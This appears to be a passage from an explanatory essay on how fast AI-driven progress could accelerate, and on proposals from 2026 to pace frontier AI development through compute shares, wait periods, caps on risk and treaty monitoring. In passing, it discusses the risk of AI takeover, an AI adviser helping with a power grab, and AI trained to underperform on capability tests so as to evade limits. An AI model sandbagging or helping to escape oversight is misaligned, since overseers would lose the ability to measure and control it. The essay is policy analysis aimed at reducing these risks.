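Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. λ is set to 0.75 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β to 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. For technology to improve ten times as fast, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21. It then has to grow 40 percent a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, which is another factor of 29 over the decade. In total, research effort has to increase by a factor of about 600.

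The conservative scenario far exceeds that requirement, and the equation then gives over 300 years of progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They put the conservative supply at ten billion-fold at one point, but their table gives 10 million-fold. Supply therefore exceeds the higher requirement by a factor of 1,000, not a million, which is still plenty if the equation holds.

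### Whether 10 million times more thinking helps enough

The equation is the weakest step in the argument. It implies that each tenfold rise in effort makes progress 5.6 times as fast no matter how many researchers there already are, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The evidence for it covers roughly a 20-fold rise in research effort since 1930.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative model, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell, where each tenfold rise in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. A 10-million-fold rise then makes progress only 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about seven times, which gives 70 years of progress. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, at the paper's own rate, reduces that to somewhat under 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept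 that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

In reply to the worry about experiments, they argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow drug trials. AI could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They calculate that if physical inputs make up 30 percent of research and don't grow at all, reaching a tenfold pace takes only 3.7 times more thinking than it otherwise would. But this assumes that thinking can replace equipment without limit, an assumption people dispute for chips in AI research.

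The estimate of a full century of progress in ten years depends on an equation that nobody has tested anywhere near this range, but even forty years of progress in ten would be a very large acceleration.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could keep improving AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which a company can run on the chips it already has. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, but manufacturers must adapt their production lines before anyone can use them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and machinery they need. Each loop takes longer to start than the one before because more of it happens in the physical world, and the last also can't start until robots can replace workers.

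The production loop may be harder to start but easier to sustain. Software improves only through new ideas, so the software loop can stall if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Twice as many automated factories can make twice as many chips and robots without any new ideas. If the extra AI improves efficiency even slightly, output more than doubles. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A takeoff that stalled in software could therefore resume years later through chip production, where outsiders could see it much more easily.

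### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of rapid growth an industrial explosion. Extra machines are currently of little use without people to run them. If robots could do nearly all manual work, an economy could make its own workers and reinvest most of its output in more robots and factories.

For example, a $100,000 robot that runs almost around the clock works about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It would earn its owner $250,000 a year, minus perhaps $25,000 in running costs, so it would pay for itself in under six months.

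*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, from Binder's more technical series, adjusts production methods to suit very cheap labour. For example, a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per ton than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap.

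| Estimate by | Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them do so | 2.5 years |
| Binder | 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | 2017 methods, maximum reinvestment | About a year |
| Binder | Methods adapted to cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Robots pay for themselves, and owners reinvest everything | Under 6 months |
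| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Industry copies itself as fast as fruit flies do | Under a week |

The fruit flies show that complex machines can reproduce that quickly, but it may not be possible to build an industry that does. The other estimates don't depend on such a large advance in technology. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

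These rates apply to an economy already equipped for rapid growth. As *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* explains, the present American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even 10 million robots a year, each working the hours of five people, would add the equivalent of only 50 million workers annually, while billions of people do physical work. Their estimates leave out robots that build robots and any help from superintelligence, so the real pace could be faster. But the main delays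 they identify are in building factories and making precision gears for robot joints, which better management can only partly shorten.

Chip production might also slow growth. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that it might be hard to double the output of such a complex industry every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity at once can make up for long lead times. Binder had not yet studied the question in detail.

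A much longer delay is possible if physical skills are far harder to automate than thinking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. But the example assumes that computing power grows by only about 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse use, AI would take over physical work after 20 years.

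### Years of progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra's yardstick from February 2026, which counts years of progress in physical technology at the old human pace, puts most of these views on one scale:

| View | Years of progress per calendar year |
|---|---|
| AI only keeps research from stagnating | 1 |
| The conservative scenario with Trammell's alternative | Nearly 4 |
| A century in a decade | 10 |
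| The conservative scenario with the standard equation | Over 30 |
| The fast view, once superintelligence exists | Hundreds or more |

The middle three rows are probably too high for this measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all fields, including mathematics and software, but Cotra counts only physical ones, so the argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones doesn't apply here.

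People who give the same date for AGI can hold views as different as those in the first and last rows. Cotra says this is partly because they mean different things by AGI. Those who expect it within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, one that is further from superintelligence. But two people could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still disagree about how much of engineering is thinking, how soon robots will follow, and how much institutions will adapt. Some expect AGI to add half a percentage point to economic growth, or merely to keep it at 2 percent.

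### What more intelligence could shorten

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei lists factors that would limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back a great deal at first, but thinks AI will find ways around many of them later.

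Experiments on cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies months, and human trials years. AI can't make cells grow arbitrarily fast, but it could choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel, and develop laboratory tests that replace some animal studies. Amodei thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast, because a few talented people make most of them, often years after they became possible. For example, biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes generally. This argument supports faster discovery more than faster cures, because cures still need trials.

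Intelligence could probably shorten construction more. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most large factories take one to two years. Binder guesses that robot crews working around the clock could build one in three to six months. Concrete would still need time to set, and some industrial equipment has to be heated slowly the first time it is used.

Such delays matter more as growth gets faster. If machines could make an economy grow at a rate *a* with no delay, and new equipment takes a time τ to start working, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

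*g* = *a*e^(−*g*τ).

If output would double every four months without delays, a six-month wait before new equipment starts working would stretch the doubling time to about seven months. Making the machines twice as productive would then shorten it only to five months. Weekly doublings would therefore need equipment that starts working within days.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Without fossil fuels, the whole automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double. AI could shorten this delay by improving solar panels and reactors, but the improved versions would have to be built first. Energy limits the speed of growth more than its eventual size, since sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans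 or deserts could supply 100 times the energy people use now.

Regulation takes time for different reasons. AI could prepare an application in minutes, but American rules require at least 15 days' notice before the drug regulator's advisers meet. In 2020 the advisers considered Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Governments could shorten such waits today. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks laws and institutions will hold it back more. Chan and colleagues also accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

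More intelligence helps least where a project needs people's consent. AI could help a developer offer a town better terms for a power line, but the town could still refuse. Binder argues that refusals would only delay an industrial explosion, because some country would accept robots and become vastly richer. That is plausible over decades, but in the first few years even a willing country would probably depend on others for chips, machine tools and minerals.

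### Decisions that cannot wait for superintelligent advice

If history since 1925 had moved ten times as fast while people thought at their usual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with people who think that making AI safe is the only thing to prepare for now, since safe superintelligence could solve the rest. Superintelligent advisers could help, but some dangers come before them. For example, a small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. Later systems might be able to restore the balance of power, but the group would control them.

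Other decisions have deadlines. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn enough to judge the advice they will get. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that deal. It might also break an earlier deal, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very hard to arrange.

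People also have to decide beforehand who will get superintelligent advice and what it will be like. An AI adviser might flatter a politician or challenge one, and might help with a power grab or refuse. Many civil servants can't yet use the best AI for sensitive work, and changing procurement and security rules takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping human preferences can wait, because both technologies will probably arrive late enough for AI to help with that work.

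## Proposals to slow the takeoff and keep people in the loop

How long each stage of a takeoff lasts depends partly on what companies and governments choose to do. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon, which would allow a slower takeoff afterward. By November 2026 Altman was proposing limits on how capable AI may become, and several other plans for slowing the last stages had appeared since July.

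### Whether waiting makes the takeoff faster

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two writers outside OpenAI, reconstructs the argument for hurrying. The argument centers on "compute overhang", the stock of chips that developers could use to train AI but don't. If companies stop training bigger models while factories keep making chips, the overhang grows. Whoever resumes training can then make one big jump instead of several small steps, and safety methods that worked on the last model may fail on the next.

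The argument also assumes that a month is worth more once powerful AI exists, because researchers can experiment on the systems that worry them and legislators can respond to problems they can see. Companies may also find it easier to coordinate while there are only a few leaders, all Western and fairly cautious. The two writers, who didn't fully accept the argument, point out that it doesn't make early AGI good in itself, because a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better if it were possible.

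The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some idea of how much an overhang matters. It assumes that the takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI lasts 18 months at full speed and that a company's compute doubles every six months. If the company pauses capability research for the first year and then goes back to spending half its compute on that research, it finishes only about five months late. The work takes 11 months instead of 18 because the company by then has four times as much compute.

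But the company doesn't have to use all that compute for research. An eighth of the larger stock equals half of the old one, so a company that used only an eighth for research would still take the full 18 months. An overhang therefore speeds up a takeoff only if the limits on using it also end. That could easily happen if a treaty collapsed, which is why the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) calls unused compute "dry tinder".

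One reader of the forum post objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months later, because chips would keep improving during the pause but algorithms wouldn't. If so, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. A third reader thought that, for safety research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months now, so the pause would not be worthwhile. That reader noted that chip production depends on a fragile supply chain, so a few countries could slow it too.

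The argument has weakened since 2023. Leading AI companies already use a large share of the world's AI compute, so hurrying would use up less overhang. They have also spent heavily on making more chips, which adds to any future overhang. And they now have close competitors, since the AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by only four to eight months.

### What the 2026 proposals would slow

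On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agreed that AI research was moving rapidly towards full automation but thought the effects were less clear.

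Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The wait could matter more than its length suggests because it would set a minimum time between generations of AI, the limit that Ord emphasised. However fast training became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six much stronger models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. People would also have at least that long to examine each model before using it in the research. But a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger it.

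The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect if AI progress were slow, so people who doubt that a takeoff is coming might accept it. Gan's equations give a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, about 21.5 months with a three-month delay, and about 25.5 months with a nine-month delay.

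Another of the project's options is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work that its competitors got free. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect their secrets.

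Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

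perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This last problem is serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at research without making it better at predicting text.

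It is also unclear whether companies should set the limits. OpenAI itself wrote in a blueprint for federal regulation that the pace of AI should be decided through democratic processes, not by any one company.

Christiano has proposed pausing work on algorithms until security improves. This would directly slow a software intelligence explosion, and companies could still sell the AI they already have. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies were complying, since a better algorithm may be only a few lines of code.

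The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a treaty instead. In the timetable summarised by *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in data centres that they audit. Plan A also calls for all AI research to be public, and for "mutually assured compute destruction" in case the treaty fails.

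| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would decide | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Automated AI development | Governments | With tools still to be developed |
| Amodei | Use of much stronger models to build the next | American government | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies |
| Altman and Brockman | Growth of AI's abilities beyond human level | Companies, by agreement | Perplexity and evidence of safeguards |
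| Christiano | Better algorithms | Companies | Hard to do from outside |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Capability research | American government | Auditors with access to company systems |
| Plan A | Development beyond top human experts | United States and China | Chip counts and data-centre inspections |

### Moving compute from capability research to safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Both figures come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters put the risk much lower.

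In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the compute that research gets. If *x* is the percentage of compute spent on capability research, the length of the takeoff in months, *T*, satisfies

2^(*T*/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) × √(50/*x*).

Halving the research share to 25 percent makes the right-hand side 1.83 × 1.41, or 2.59, so the takeoff lasts 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

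The risk of losing control in any month depends on how capable AI is, how fast it is improving and how much people have learned about making it safe:

monthly danger = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running AI at its present level, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down prolongs exposure to *h* but gives *S* more time to grow before stronger AI exists.

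| Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Length of takeoff | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% |
| 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18 months | 58% |
| 25% | 5% | 70% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 25% | 67.3% | 30 months | 16% |

The 66 percent comes from solving the model's equations for that case, and the other risks are Gan's own results. In the second row, the company reduces risk without any delay by taking compute from customers. If it instead uses about 26 percent of its compute for safety for roughly the first year and 5 percent afterwards, customers lose the same amount overall, but the risk falls to 52 percent because early knowledge makes every later stage safer.

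The model's most important assumption is how well safety research works. A month of it at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan chose that figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model therefore can't be evidence that slowing down works, because it assumes that it does.

If safety research is a quarter as productive, the 30-month takeoff in the last row has a risk of about 60 percent instead of 16 percent. If the research achieves nothing, the risk is about 80 percent, which is higher than in a full-speed takeoff because people spend longer alongside dangerous AI. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

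The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1 percent a month. Fixed shares of compute determine how long the takeoff lasts but leave its risk uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Gan tests a cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, which causes a year's delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, the total risk is about 20 percentage points higher than at full speed, because even a low monthly risk adds up over so many months.

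Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project dislikes fixed shares partly because they cause most of their delay early, when AI is less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. In Gan's model, the best time for a year-long pause is at the very start, because the knowledge gained then makes everything that follows safer. This holds even though three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what people learn early becomes useless later. The best pause then starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, which is a small gain given the danger of starting too late.

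### Rivals, theft and secret research

A slowdown in one country could let another overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. This is longer than the present American lead because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms, and there would be no new ones to learn from. On this estimate, the United States could slow down by about a year without falling behind.

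Theft could make that year much shorter, but it also weakens the case for racing. The project says that American AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China might get superhuman AI soon after they built it. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might end up with a larger lead. This supports Christiano's plan to put security before better algorithms.

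But Gan finds that two ways of slowing down, a monthly cap on risk and a delay in using new models for research, can make the leading country's AI safer while making the world less safe. Both cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when AI is very powerful and a rival that keeps racing can catch up. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

A treaty would avoid this problem only if each country could detect secret research in time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would at first need 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years into a pause, it would need less than six, because its compute would have kept growing. More monitoring can make up for the shorter warning, but after 18.9 months the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, about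 half the length of the five-year pause in Plan A.

These dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, so they aren't forecasts of when a treaty would fail. But they show why a long pause needs more than an initial count of chips. Plan A would probably also have to limit the growth of compute or make monitoring much cheaper.

### Gaming the rules and regulatory capture

Companies would have strong reasons to evade limits. The AI Futures Project warns that they could stockpile training data before a pause, have an outside firm generate more, or train on records of their customers' use. It proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and relying on auditors and whistleblowers to enforce this. A company might also train its AI to do badly on capability tests. Auditors could check for this by training the model on research tasks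 and seeing how much it improved.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, so that auditors have the information they need. These reports would also help outsiders estimate *r*. They suggest that governments consider testing or running some automated research systems on isolated networks, and preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre so that people could stop a dangerous project without shutting down everything else.

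David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules for its own benefit, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Large companies can more easily afford outside testing and risk assessments, so rules that also covered small developers could protect the leading companies from competition. This is a good reason to apply such rules only to the most capable systems, but a weaker objection to the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mainly slow the leading companies.

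Governments could also abuse the rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system might let a government slow every company except a favourite. The AI Futures Project thinks this danger is greatest with risk assessments, because bias in an assessor's judgment is hard to prove. Minimum shares of compute are cruder, but they apply equally to every leading company, and cheating is easier to prove.

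The project's members are confident that strong limits should begin around the time an Automated Coder arrives, but they disagree about whether to impose them now. They all support an immediate trial of moderate limits, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety research. The trial would give governments and auditors some practice before AI starts doing most of the research.
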